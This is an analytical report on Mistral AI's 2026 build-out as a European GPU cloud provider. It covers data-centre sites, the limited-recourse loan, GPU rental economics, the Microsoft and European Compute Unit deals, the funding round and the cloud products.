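### Les Ulis and Paris South are the same place

Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), published on 28 May, describes a 10 MW data centre at Les Ulis that would run only inference and open in the third quarter of the year. It does not name a landlord. On the same day, Digital Realty (2026), an American data-centre company, announced that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus, but did not mention Les Ulis.

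Les Ulis and Paris South are two names for the same site. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) places the Paris South campus in Les Ulis and gives the same size and purpose. Adding the two announcements together would therefore count 10 MW of Mistral's capacity twice.

Mistral said the site would give it "direct control over capacity" and so reduce the risks in its supply of computing. It will control the machines, but as a tenant it still depends on Digital Realty for the building. Digital Realty emphasised low latency, a short delay between a customer's request and the response. A signal crosses France in a few thousandths of a second, so low latency matters little to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. Jérôme Totel of Data4, a French competitor of Digital Realty, told DCD in 2025 that his company saw few AI applications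 that benefited from low latency.

Speed was probably the more practical attraction. Digital Realty already had a campus connected to many companies' networks, and Mistral expected to open there within about four months of the announcement. Mistral did not say which GPUs it would install. Ten megawatts would run roughly 3,000 to 6,000 Blackwell GPUs, depending on how much of the power went to other equipment. Neither company seems to have announced the opening since.

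### What €1.2 billion buys in Sweden

The Swedish site is in Borlänge, north-west of Stockholm. The Swedish company EcoDataCenter owns the site and will design, build and operate the data centre, and Mistral will install Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell (EcoDataCenter, 2026). The partners expect to open it in 2027 and use it to develop and run Mistral's next models. BeBeez reported that Mistral would lease capacity from EcoDataCenter, although several headlines described Mistral as building the data centre.

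The two companies described the €1.2 billion as a "strategic, long-term investment" and did not break it down. Heise's *European AI Autonomy* reports that the site will start with 23 MW. That is about €52 million per megawatt, far too much for a building alone. DCD reported that Colt, another data-centre company, was spending €2.3 billion on five French data centres to bring its capacity in the country to 170 MW, or roughly €14 million per megawatt. The Swedish sum must therefore include the GPUs, and it may include years of rent or a later expansion. It is unclear how much of it Mistral has to pay before the site earns anything.

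Mistral is to run the GPUs at each of its sites, which stood as follows at the end of the year:

| Site | Landlord | Power | GPUs | Use | Promised opening | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | Not announced, probably Eclairion | 30 MW if it has 18,000 GPUs | GB200s, probably fewer than 18,000 | Mistral's models, then outside customers | 2025 | In production since February |
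| Bruyères-le-Châtel | Eclairion | 44 MW, probably including the first cluster | 13,800 GB300s | Training and inference | 2025, later the second quarter of 2026 | GB300s on offer, completion not announced |
| Les Ulis | Digital Realty | 10 MW | Not announced | Inference | Third quarter of 2026 | Opening not announced |
| Borlänge | EcoDataCenter | 23 MW at first | Vera Rubin | Training and inference | 2027 | Opening still due in 2027 |

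### The goal of 200 MW

If the first cluster is part of the 44 MW, these sites add up to 77 MW. Mistral's goal for the end of 2027 is 200 MW. Linklaters wrote that Mistral wanted to "secure" that much, which could mean only signing leases, whereas Nvidia wrote of 200 MW of computing capacity. If the goal is computing capacity, Mistral has to find another 123 MW and get machines running on it in about a year.

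Some of the capacity could come from a larger site in Borlänge, which EcoDataCenter says has room to expand. Customers were already queuing in 2025 for Eclairion's other 60 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Campus IA should have its first grid connection by the end of 2027, but it may not have any finished buildings by then.

Mistral may find money as hard to secure as electricity. W.Media put the cost of its programme in France and Sweden at €4 billion. Subtracting the €1.2 billion Swedish investment and the March loan leaves about €2.1 billion for the missing 123 MW, or €17 million per megawatt. That is a third of the Swedish figure and little more than Colt is paying for data centres without GPUs. Either the Swedish investment pays for much more than 23 MW, or Mistral will need to raise more than €4 billion to reach its goal. It has also set a further target of 1 GW by 2030.

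### Who lent the $830 million, and for what

The seven lenders were five French banks (Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis), Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Two of the French banks had other reasons to want the project to succeed. Bpifrance is the state's investment bank and Mistral's partner in Campus IA, and BNP Paribas had publicly supported the launch of Mistral Compute. Not all seven lenders were therefore disinterested, though HSBC and MUFG had no duty to support French industrial policy.

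Mistral's law firm, Gide, says the loan consists of about $720 million and €94 million. The dollars are probably for the chips, which come from an American company, and the euros for work in France. Laurent converts the total to €722 million, which fits Gide's figures. *'Europe needs AI cloud infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) gives €750 million, which is too high.

Borrowing mostly in dollars is a risk for Mistral because it earns much of its revenue in euros. If the euro fell by 10%, repaying the dollar part would cost about €70 million more. Both law firms had hedging or derivatives specialists on the deal, so Mistral has probably paid for some protection against changes in exchange rates or interest rates.

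Dividing the loan and the site's power by the number of GPUs gives two useful figures:

$830 million ÷ 13,800 = about $60,000 borrowed per GPU

44 MW ÷ 13,800 = about 3.2 kW of site power per GPU

The $60,000 is the amount borrowed per GPU, which differs from the price Mistral paid for each one. Part of the loan covers installing and running the machines, which would make the price lower. But Gide says the loan will "contribute to" funding the purchase, so Mistral must also be using its own money, and that would raise the price. If the banks lent three-quarters of the cost, for example, the whole project would cost about $80,000 per GPU.

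The 3.2 kW per GPU is almost twice each GPU's 1.7 kW share of a full rack's power. Laurent describes the 44 MW as power for computing equipment, so cooling doesn't explain the difference. The difference is another sign that the 44 MW also supplies the older GB200s, or that Mistral has room for more machines.

### What the banks can claim

Linklaters calls the loan the first "limited recourse financing" of GPU infrastructure in Europe. This means the lender relies mainly on one project's income and assets for repayment, and can pursue the rest of the company only in circumstances listed in the contract. With an ordinary company loan, an unpaid lender can pursue everything the borrower owns. If the data centre failed, Mistral might lose the GPUs but keep its models and its other business.

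Mistral has not published the loan's terms, including its interest rate, length and security. Lenders in such deals normally take a claim over the equipment, the customer contracts and the account that receives customers' payments. The equipment is worth less to them than a building would be, because a bank that seized 192 racks in Essonne would need somebody to run or buy them, possibly while other owners of the same chips were also selling.

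Customer contracts may therefore matter more than the chips. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that works on such loans, describes data-centre operators raising money against the rent customers have agreed to pay and using it to buy GPUs. Nvidia may have been an unusual customer of this kind for Mistral. Gide says the computing capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel "will notably be made available to Nvidia", in connection with the Blackwell design, but does not say how much Nvidia will get or whether it will pay.

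If Nvidia is a paying customer, the banks can rely on one of the world's richest companies for part of the rent. Nvidia would then be Mistral's shareholder, supplier and customer at once, and its payments would be weak evidence of demand from European companies. Clifford Chance sees the same pattern elsewhere, with chip companies involved in everything from developing data centres to buying their output.

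### Why borrow for something that ages so fast

The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* points out that Mistral did not have to give up any shares to borrow the money. Raising €722 million from investors at September's valuation would have given them about 6% of the company. They would have kept that stake even after the GPUs were scrapped, whereas a bank's claim ends when the loan is repaid.

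Debt also suits equipment that can earn rent as soon as it is running, because the owner can use the rent to repay the loan in instalments. It is much less suitable for research, since a new model may earn nothing for a year, or may never earn anything. By borrowing for the GPUs, Mistral could keep more of its investors' cash for research.

Mistral has to repay the loan before the GPUs stop earning enough to cover it, and their earnings may fall quickly. Nvidia says Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, at a tenth of the cost per token. That is Nvidia's best case, and the GB300 is somewhat better than the GB200. But even a threefold improvement would let owners of the new chips charge much less for the same work. Mistral plans to install Vera Rubin in Borlänge in 2027, perhaps only a year after Bruyères-le-Châtel opens, so its Swedish machines will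 compete with the ones it is still paying for in France.

### How idle GPUs endanger repayment

A short loan avoids leaving Mistral owing money on old chips, but it makes each instalment larger. If Mistral had to repay the $830 million over five years in equal instalments at 8% interest, it would owe about $208 million a year, roughly half the annualised revenue it reported in February. The payments would come to about $1.72 an hour for each GPU, whether or not anyone was using it.

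Suppose also that the landlord, electricity, staff and repairs cost 80 cents per GPU per hour, and that a GB300 rents for $4 an hour, a third more than Koyeb charged for an H200. Each GPU then costs $2.52 an hour and has to be rented out for 63% of the time to cover that. If newer chips push the rent down to $3, it has to be rented out for 84% of the time. The whole cluster of 13,800 would make or lose the following amounts each year:

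| Share of hours rented out | At $4 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $131 million gain | $22 million gain |
| 70% | $34 million gain | $51 million loss |
| 50% | $63 million loss | $123 million loss |

At $2.50 an hour, Koyeb's price for an H100, the cluster would lose money even if it were never idle. These prices and costs are assumptions, and different ones would move the break-even point. But most of the costs are fixed, so a modest fall in use or price would still turn a gain into a loss. Banks usually want a margin too, and if they required 30% more cash than the instalments, Mistral would have to rent out the GPUs 76% of the time at $4 an hour.

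Mistral can fill unrented hours with its own training, but this brings in no cash for the next instalment. If it kept half the cluster for itself and rented out the rest at $4, it would need $63 million a year from its other income (bottom row of the table). That could still be worthwhile, since Mistral would otherwise pay CoreWeave or another cloud for the same hours. But the project's income would then depend partly on payments from Mistral, which The Decoder thought unlikely to be profitable soon. A lender with limited recourse has little protection if the project's main customer is also its owner.

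Software that pools many customers on the same GPUs, as Koyeb's does, can raise the share of GPU hours that customers pay for. But it can't create customers, and banks prefer signed contracts to demand forecasts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that by August Mistral was asking large companies to commit for several years to capacity that did not yet exist.

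## July to September 2026: selling capacity to Microsoft and European companies

Microsoft was the first company to announce a large order for capacity that Mistral was still building. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" to expand AI infrastructure in Europe. Mistral would use thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, and Microsoft committed to using part of the new capacity. Mistral made a similar offer to European companies three weeks later.

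### Two deals in one announcement

The announcement combined a computing deal with a deal about models. Under the computing deal, Microsoft pays Mistral for the use of GPUs. Microsoft and Mistral wrote that Microsoft would use them to develop AI and to deliver its own cloud and AI services, which suggests that Microsoft can also run other developers' models on them. Azure customers will also be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin's Reuters report, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, which includes a joint interview with Arthur Mensch and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

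Microsoft was already renting capacity from neoclouds in this way, but the arrangement was newer for Mistral, which now supplied computing to one of the clouds that distribute its models. The neocloud label described Mistral much better than it had in February.

In the second deal, Microsoft distributes Mistral's models. Microsoft added Mistral Medium 3.5, a language model, and OCR 4, which processes documents, to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It also added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Businesses can also run Mistral's open models on Azure Local, which brings Microsoft's cloud services to a customer's own machines, even ones with no outside connection. The two companies planned to look for customers together, pay for trial projects and hand out Azure credits.

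The bank with the chatbot could now pay Microsoft to use Medium 3.5, and Microsoft could run the model on GPUs it rented from Mistral. Mistral would then presumably earn money from both the model and the GPUs. But the companies used the word "multibillion" only for the infrastructure agreement, so it doesn't indicate Microsoft's expected sales of the models.

### What the companies kept private

Microsoft and Mistral did not disclose the sum, the contract's length or Microsoft's share of the capacity, and Mensch declined to give Reuters specifics. Their announcement did not make clear who would spend the billions it mentioned, since an infrastructure agreement could include Mistral's own spending on chips. Dastin, who had interviewed both sides, reported that Microsoft had agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure, so that is the better reading.

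"Multibillion" leaves a very wide range. If a GPU rents for $4 an hour around the clock, the price assumed earlier for a GB300, Microsoft's money would pay for the following numbers of GPUs:

| Total paid | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 19,000 | 11,400 | 5,700 |
| $5 billion | 47,600 | 28,500 | 14,300 |

Most of the GPU counts in the table are too high, because the companies wrote of "thousands" of GPUs and Microsoft gets only part of the capacity. Vera Rubin GPUs probably rent for more than $4, which would lower the counts, but the contract is still more likely to be worth about $2 billion than $5 billion unless it is very long. Even $2 billion over five years would be $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's annualised revenue in January.

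The timing of Microsoft's payments also matters. If Microsoft pays in advance, Mistral can buy chips with the money. If it pays monthly once the machines are running, Mistral has to borrow first, with only the contract to show lenders. Reuters used the word "fund" in its headline about Microsoft's role in the expansion, which suggests payment in advance, but neither company has confirmed this. Microsoft was already an investor in Mistral and received no new shares in the deal.

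The location is unclear too. Dastin mentions data centres in France, but the only site where Mistral has announced Vera Rubin GPUs is Borlänge in Sweden, which is due to open in 2027. Mistral must be planning either to install them in France as well or to start Azure customers on its GB300s.

### How European Compute Units work

On 11 August, Mistral offered companies a way to reserve capacity through multi-year commitments. Mistral converts each commitment into European Compute Units (ECUs), which give the customer access to infrastructure that Mistral builds. Mistral said customers could use the capacity for any product on Mistral Compute and change the mix as their needs changed. For example, a manufacturer could train a model on reserved GPUs and later use the same commitment to run it.

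Customers commit for around five years and cannot leave early, Timothée Lacroix told European Business Magazine, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Mistral did not include the five-year term in its announcement, and it has not published the capacity, price or delivery dates attached to an ECU.

VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* compares ECUs to power-purchase agreements, in which a company promises to buy electricity for many years from a project that hasn't been built yet, such as a wind farm. The developer uses that promise to borrow the money to build it. The comparison explains well what Mistral gains, but it fits the buyer less well, because electricity is just as useful in the fifth year as in the first, while an hour on a five-year-old GPU is worth much less than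 an hour on a new one.

Much therefore depends on what an ECU measures. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 GPUs for five years at a fixed $4 an hour. It will pay

1,000 × 8,760 hours × 5 years × $4 = about $175 million.

If the market price then falls by 20% a year, the same hours would cost about $118 million from a cloud with no long contract, so the company would have overpaid by $57 million. If GPUs become scarcer and the price rises, the company would have saved money. But an ECU could also be a sum of money that the customer spends at Mistral's current prices. The customer would then get more computing as prices fell, and Mistral would earn less for each hour of it.

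### Who loses if the machines are late

Mistral and its customers share the risk of late delivery, although The Next Web concludes that the buyer accepts it. If customers pay nothing until the machines are running, a delay leaves them without the capacity, and they have to rent elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. Mistral meanwhile receives no money from them and may still owe instalments to its banks and rent to its landlord, so it could easily lose more than they do.

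Customers who pay in advance take a much greater risk because they are in effect lending money to a young company. If it failed, they might get neither the computing nor their money back. The usual protection against a long delay is a clause that reduces the price or lets the customer leave. Lacroix's "no early exit" probably refers to customers who change their minds, but no published contract shows whether it also covers customers who are still waiting.

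ECU customers are also competing with others for capacity. Microsoft has a claim on the new capacity, Nvidia is to use some of the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Mistral needs GPUs to train its own models. If only half of a site is ready on time, somebody will have to wait, and a company with a multibillion-dollar contract has probably negotiated priority. A smaller customer would want to know what priority it has before signing for five years.

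### The first five customers

The Next Web, citing the news site Sifted, names five companies in what Mistral calls its anchor group: ASML; Amadeus, a Spanish travel-booking software company; Capgemini, a French IT services firm; Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution; and CMA CGM, a French shipping group.

None of the ten launch partners Mistral named for its cloud in June 2025 is in this group. Some may rent computing from Mistral in other ways, but the absence of all ten supports the earlier doubt about how much demand that list represented.

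The new list is better evidence because Lacroix has described binding terms, but the customers' chief executives were vague in the statements Mistral AI published. Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM wrote about Mistral products that thousands of the company's employees were already using. Luis Maroto of Amadeus wrote that businesses need the confidence to make long commitments, but did not mention any that Amadeus had made. Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts welcomed "a European neocloud capable of competing on a global scale". None of them gave an amount, and Mistral wrote that it "is bringing together" the customers, which suggests that it was still recruiting.

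Each commitment could be for a few million euros or a few hundred million. Capgemini may also want some of its capacity for clients' projects, in which case its order would depend on demand from companies that have not signed anything.

### Had Mistral sold a gigawatt?

Mistral AI wrote that it planned to build "up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030", but did not say that customers had bought it. Dastin reported this target in July, before Mistral offered any ECUs, so it can't be a total of the orders that came in August. The headline of Stanciuc's article on these commitments, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, is therefore wrong to say that Mistral pre-sold the capacity, although it is true that Mistral has not built it yet.

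The 1 GW figure is also implausible as a total. If five customers had bought that much between them, each would have taken 200 MW on average, more than four times the power of the site where Mistral trains its own models. A shipping company or a travel-software firm has no obvious use for 200 MW. Mistral AI also still invites companies on its website to "reserve AI compute capacity in Europe", so it has evidently not sold out.

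As a building plan, 1 GW is about 23 times the 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel and 13 times the 77 MW at all the sites Mistral has announced. The Next Web makes the existing capacity look larger than it is by adding a separate 40 MW cluster at Eclairion's data centre, which is almost certainly the same site. If Mistral reaches its goal of 200 MW at the end of 2027 and has until the end of 2030 for the rest, it must add

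(1,000 − 200) ÷ 3 = about 267 MW a year.

That is six sites the size of Bruyères-le-Châtel every year, and the first one was running months late. The Next Web also cites scarce grid connections, planning delays and a shortage of skilled workers, problems that affect every data-centre company in Europe.

Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. This is fairly close to the €52 million per megawatt of Mistral's Swedish investment, which makes it more likely that the Swedish sum includes the GPUs. If banks lent three-quarters of the $50 billion on the terms assumed for the March loan (five years at 8% interest), Mistral would have to repay about $9.4 billion a year once everything was built. By comparison, it hoped to reach annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2026.

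The words "up to" in the promise matter because Mistral can build in stages and stop if too few customers sign. It said the commitments would help determine how much it builds and where.

### Are investors real customers?

The Next Web objects that some of the first customers are not independent of Mistral. ASML is Mistral's main shareholder, so it gains if a long list of orders raises Mistral's value. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which already wanted a French AI champion before Mistral had a cloud. Caisse des Dépôts also co-owns Bpifrance, which has lent to Mistral and holds shares in it. The objection extends to Microsoft, another shareholder, but Microsoft rents from so many clouds that its stake is hardly needed to explain this deal.

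The objection is sound if an order from ASML is treated as evidence about the wider market. A European manufacturer with no stake in Mistral would compare Mistral's price and reliability with those of CoreWeave or AWS, and ASML's order does not show how Mistral would do in that comparison.

A bank assessing ASML's order cares whether ASML can pay and whether it can leave, regardless of ASML's ties to Mistral. In July, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, was considering a loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion Mistral project to build GPU capacity in France and Sweden. The EIB wrote in *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) that European companies invest too little in such infrastructure because upfront costs are high, and because future demand and the equipment's useful life are uncertain.

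A five-year contract removes much of the last two uncertainties. In the earlier example of Mistral's 13,800 GB300s, each GPU cost $2.52 an hour including loan repayments, so at a market price of $3 an hour Mistral had to rent out 84% of the hours to break even. Suppose customers have signed for half of the hours at a fixed $4. That brings in an average of $2 for every available hour. To cover the remaining 52 cents, Mistral needs to rent out another 17% of the hours at $3. The break-even point falls from 84% to 67%, and the bank already knows which customers will cover most of the cost.

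So the orders can be useful to Mistral even if they are weak evidence of demand. The danger is that Mistral borrows against orders from friendly customers to build a data centre that will need ordinary ones. Five years is also short compared with the life of a building and its grid connection. After that, Mistral will have to find new customers for ageing machines or replace them. The EIB's own loan was still under appraisal in July, and neither side seems to have announced an approval since.

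### The €3 billion round

On 8 September, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion (about $24 billion) including the new money, nearly twice its valuation a year earlier. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the fundraising the largest equity round ever by a European technology company.

Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads were the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund managed by the investment firm EQT. BlackRock and the state of Luxembourg were among the other new investors, and ASML, Nvidia and Bpifrance invested again. Techzine pointed out that Samsung was the second chip-industry company in a row to lead a Mistral round. Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that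 Microsoft did not take part.

The investors received about 14% of the company. Mistral seems to be keeping roughly to its earlier practice of buying GPUs with loans and funding research with shareholders' money. It put research, including more computing capacity for training, first among the uses of the new money. It also mentioned infrastructure, sales and expansion abroad, but didn't say how much each would get. Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, also reports that the money will buy computing infrastructure for training.

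Mistral will probably also use some of the €3 billion to fund its cloud alongside loans, since banks rarely lend the full cost of a project. It still needs about 123 MW to reach its 2027 goal of 200 MW, which would cost about $6.2 billion (€5.3 billion) at Mensch's figure of $50 million per megawatt. If lenders provided three-quarters, Mistral would have to find €1.3 billion itself, less than half of what it raised in September. Sites and time therefore now look like bigger obstacles than money.

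The other 800 MW would cost another $40 billion. Even if Mistral borrowed three-quarters of that, it would need about €8.6 billion of its own. Raising that much would take nearly three more funding rounds of this size, with none of the money going to research. Mistral could earn part of it by 2030, but only if it grows very fast.

Mistral also said it was "the only AI company in the world" building the full stack of open-weight models, infrastructure, computing capacity and products. Techzine noted that Google does all of this too, since it publishes the open-weight Gemma models, though no other European company does.

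### HUMAIN is not a customer for the European cloud

Between the ECU offer and the funding round, Mistral announced an agreement with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. Mistral (2026) presented it, along with the Microsoft deal and the ECUs, as one of several steps to give customers more local computing capacity. A reader could easily take it for another sale of capacity on Mistral Compute.

Mistral would be the tenant in the infrastructure part of this arrangement. It "will explore" using HUMAIN's data centres to meet demand in the region. The two companies also plan to develop advanced models and adapt them for local use, starting with cybersecurity and voice. They want to build frontier models, the most capable kind, that work well in Arabic, and to sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia.

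Mistral and HUMAIN valued the collaboration in the hundreds of millions of euros but did not say who would pay whom, or over how many years. They also warned that later commercial agreements could change the outcome, which suggests they had not settled the main terms. If Mistral rents machines from HUMAIN, it could run its cloud software on them and serve customers in the Middle East. Koyeb's engineers had run cloud software on rented servers for years. None of that capacity would count towards the one-gigawatt target for Europe.

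### Revenue at the end of 2026

Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters on the day of the September round that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. This largely settles the earlier confusion about the goal, which is in dollars and refers to the rate of sales at year-end. According to Deutscher, Mistral made a very similar forecast, of $80 million a month, in April.

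Bergqvist gave a forecast, though, and did not say how much Mistral was earning in September. The latest actual figure, $400 million or more, is from January, and Mistral does not seem to have published a newer one by early December. Bergqvist's statement that Mistral was "on track" deserves some weight, because the finance chief had just raised €3 billion from investors who will have seen the accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining $600 million Mistral had already added.

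Mistral has not published a split between models and computing either. Deutscher describes it as making money from hosted models and development tools and does not mention GPU rental. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), published in October, describes Mistral as trying to secure revenue from research, infrastructure and applications, but gives no figures for any of the three. It praises the company's progress but warns that Mistral has to make these businesses work together without taking on the constraints of all of them.

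If Mistral rented out half of its 13,800 GB300s at $4 an hour each, it would earn about $242 million a year, roughly a quarter of the $1 billion. Models and software would have to bring in the rest, and probably more, because Mistral also needs those GPUs itself. Vera Rubin machines in Sweden can't bring in rent before 2027.

Companies sometimes include signed contracts in recurring revenue before the service has started. Reuters does not give Bergqvist's definition. If his figure includes Microsoft's order or the ECUs, Mistral could reach $1 billion with much lower sales in December.

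Mistral says it serves more than 125 large companies. Even if all of the $1 billion came from 125 of them, they would pay an average of $8 million each. A Microsoft contract at the low end of the range, $2 billion over five years, would bring in as much each year as 50 of those customers.

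## Late 2026: what Mistral's cloud offers and what became of Koyeb

Companies too small to sign a contract like Microsoft's can still use Mistral's cloud, and some services require only an API key. Mistral AI's *Build your AI with Mistral* divides the cloud into two parts. One provides models from Mistral and other developers through a single API, and the other rents out dedicated GPUs in Europe. Customers can also use Studio, Mistral's platform for building AI applications, on the same machines.

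On 11 August 2026, Mistral AI made its regional endpoints generally available and released the Priority Tier as a public preview, an early version that customers can already use.

| Service | How customers get it | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Models through the global API | Online, with an API key | By the token |
| Regional endpoints | Generally available | 10% above the list price |
| Priority Tier | Public preview, set up by Mistral's sales staff | 75% above the list price |
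| Managed agents and apps in Studio | Released in autumn 2026 | No hosting price in the API price list |
| Dedicated GPUs and clusters | By contract | None |
| European Compute Units | By multi-year commitment | None |

### Training a model

Mistral publishes no GPU prices, so a drug company that wants to use its cloud to train an open model further on scientific papers and laboratory records has to start by contacting it. In May 2026 the contact form had a question about how many GPUs a company needed, in bands from 1–10 to more than 5,000. Mistral also used the form to invite companies to become "design partners" and comment on what was coming, so it was still working out the product two months after its first outside customers arrived.

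The drug company then decides how much of the work to leave to Mistral. If it rents bare metal, it installs its own software. If it rents a managed cluster, Mistral supplies SLURM and Kubernetes. SLURM is a queue for jobs that finish. An engineer writes a short script that requests 72 GPUs for three days and names the program to run. Once all 72 are free, SLURM starts the program on them together, then releases them afterwards. Kubernetes is better for programs that should run continuously, such as a website. The engineer asks for three running copies, and Kubernetes replaces any that fail.

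CoreWeave runs SLURM on top of Kubernetes so that training and inference can share a cluster, and Mistral used that service. Mistral now offers SLURM and Kubernetes itself but has not explained how it combines them.

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so this job needs

6 × 24 billion × 100 billion = 1.44 × 10²² calculations.

If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, that is 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 56 hours on one rack of 72 GPUs. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for a GB300, the company would pay $16,000. Mistral is asking cloud customers to commit for five years, and it isn't clear that it would take such a small order.

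While the job runs, the engineer can watch each GPU's temperature, power use and memory errors. Memory errors can be an early sign that a GPU is failing. Employees log in with their normal company accounts, and Mistral AI links each person's role to a SLURM account, so their employer can stop a trainee from taking over the cluster by accident.

Other customers use the same cables and switches, so Mistral separates customers with EVPN-VXLAN, a standard way to give each one a virtual network that the others cannot reach. It also encrypts stored files, and customers can supply the key themselves. If the drug company withdraws its key, Mistral can no longer read the files. But the GPUs have to work on readable data, so the company still has to trust Mistral during training.

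Once the model is finished, the company can test it on the same cluster and publish it to a private API, so it doesn't have to move a large model to another cloud. Mistral advertised this in May as "push-button promotion" from experiments to production. Most of the other features are standard among the better GPU clouds.

### Serving an application

The bank with the chatbot has an easier start, because it can see the prices. Its typical question still takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Mistral AI's *Pricing* gives Medium 3.5 a price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, almost four times the price of Medium 3 in May 2025. One million questions would cost:

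| Model and service | Cost |
|---|---|
| Medium 3 at its May 2025 launch price | $1,400 |
| Medium 3.5, global endpoint | $5,250 |
| Medium 3.5, EU endpoint | $5,775 |
| Medium 3.5, Priority Tier | $9,188 |
| Medium 3.5, Priority Tier and EU endpoint | $9,700–10,100 |
| Mistral Large 3, global endpoint | $1,450 |
| GLM 5.3, global endpoint | $4,120 |

The price of combining the two services is a range because Mistral doesn't specify whether it adds the surcharges or multiplies them.

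An endpoint is the internet address where the bank's program sends its questions. Mistral doesn't guarantee where it processes questions sent to the global endpoint. According to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*, the EU endpoint uses data centres in the EU and in EFTA countries such as Norway and Switzerland, and a third endpoint uses data centres in the United States. Some account and billing data may still leave the chosen region.

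The regional endpoints also don't support Mistral's older Agents API, file storage or batch processing, which gives customers a 50% discount for waiting up to a day for answers. If the bank wants to summarise a million old complaints overnight at half price, it has to use the global endpoint and give up its choice of location, even though complaints are the sort of data a bank wants to keep in Europe.

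The Priority Tier moves the bank's questions to the front of the queue when the service is busy, up to a limit that Mistral's staff set for each model. Suppose the limit is 600 requests a minute. Card payments fail one morning, and 1,000 customers a minute ask the chatbot why. The first 600 requests each minute get priority. Mistral handles the other 400 as ordinary traffic, which is charged at the ordinary price, can take minutes to answer and has no uptime commitment. The bank can ask for a higher limit, though Mistral may need advance notice.

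Mistral also gives two figures for the uptime it guarantees. On its main cloud page, it promises 99.9%, with financial compensation if it falls short, while Mistral AI's *Priority Tier* gives 99.5%. At 99.5%, the service could be down for about 44 hours a year, five times as long as at 99.9%. One of the pages may be out of date, so the bank should rely on the figure in its contract.

### Letting Mistral run the application

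So far the bank has run the chatbot program itself and bought only the answers. Since the autumn, Mistral has offered to run more of the program. Mistral AI's *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio* introduced managed agents, which can run code in sandboxes and hand parts of a task to other agents. It also introduced hosted apps, where employees can check results or approve an action.

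A developer can test a program on a laptop and deploy it with one command. If the program is a workflow, which carries out a fixed series of steps, the developer can also push the code to GitHub for Mistral to build and run. According to Mistral AI's *Studio*, agents and workflows can run either on Mistral's cloud or on the customer's own machines, while apps run only on Mistral's cloud. Only customers on the Enterprise plan get the tools that record each step an agent takes and compare versions before release. A smaller company without that plan can still put an agent into production, but it will find it much harder to work out why the agent went wrong.

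The Spanish bank ABANCA runs Studio in its own cloud environment and gets its inference from Mistral, while BNP Paribas runs Studio on its own infrastructure because its AI systems handle some of its most sensitive processes. BNP Paribas was one of the ten companies that backed Mistral Compute at its launch in June 2025, but it seems to want Mistral's software more than its machines.

### Looking for Koyeb

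Mistral doesn't mention Koyeb on its main cloud page or in its introduction to Studio. This is weak evidence about whether it still uses Koyeb's technology, since companies often drop the names of small products they buy, and a customer who pays by the token has no reason to care which program starts the servers.

Koyeb continued to improve its own platform after the deal. In *Changelog #112*, its first after the February announcement, Koyeb reported that sandboxes and web services became ready 30–50% faster and that it had fixed a fault that sometimes put applications to sleep immediately after deployment. The changelog also included a tutorial for Vibe, Mistral's assistant for coding and office work. This changelog appears to be the last numbered one on Koyeb's forum, which suggests that the engineers soon had other work.

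Koyeb's website still has a sign-up button and a notice that all systems are operational. The founders do not seem to have described the integration publicly since February, so the best clues are in the products Mistral has released.

Studio's new hosting is the most promising of them. Koyeb had spent years developing a service that takes code from GitHub, builds it and runs it, and Mistral released something very similar about eight months after Koyeb's engineers were due to arrive. Many other clouds deploy code this way too, but Mistral had just bought a team that knew how to build such a service and had good reason to use it.

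Mistral's sandboxes may well run on Koyeb's microVMs, but they are not just Koyeb's product under a new name. Mistral AI's *sandbox environment* describes a standard Linux system for coding agents. The system can reach the internet but cannot be reached from outside. Customers cannot yet configure it, while Koyeb already let them choose between a CPU and a GPU.

Mistral lists its code-execution tool at $30 per 1,000 calls, or three cents each. For three cents, a Koyeb customer could run the smallest sandbox for more than eight hours. The products aren't equivalent, and some calls need a bigger machine, but Mistral should have plenty of room for profit if its costs are anything like Koyeb's prices.

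Koyeb probably contributed little to the rented clusters, which use SLURM and Kubernetes, whereas Koyeb ran its customers' applications with Nomad. But Mistral has added B300 GPUs and x86 processors to its listed hardware, and these would suit Koyeb's software better than the 72-GPU racks did. B300s usually come in servers of eight, the largest size Koyeb offered, and Koyeb customers' existing container images could run on x86 without rebuilding.

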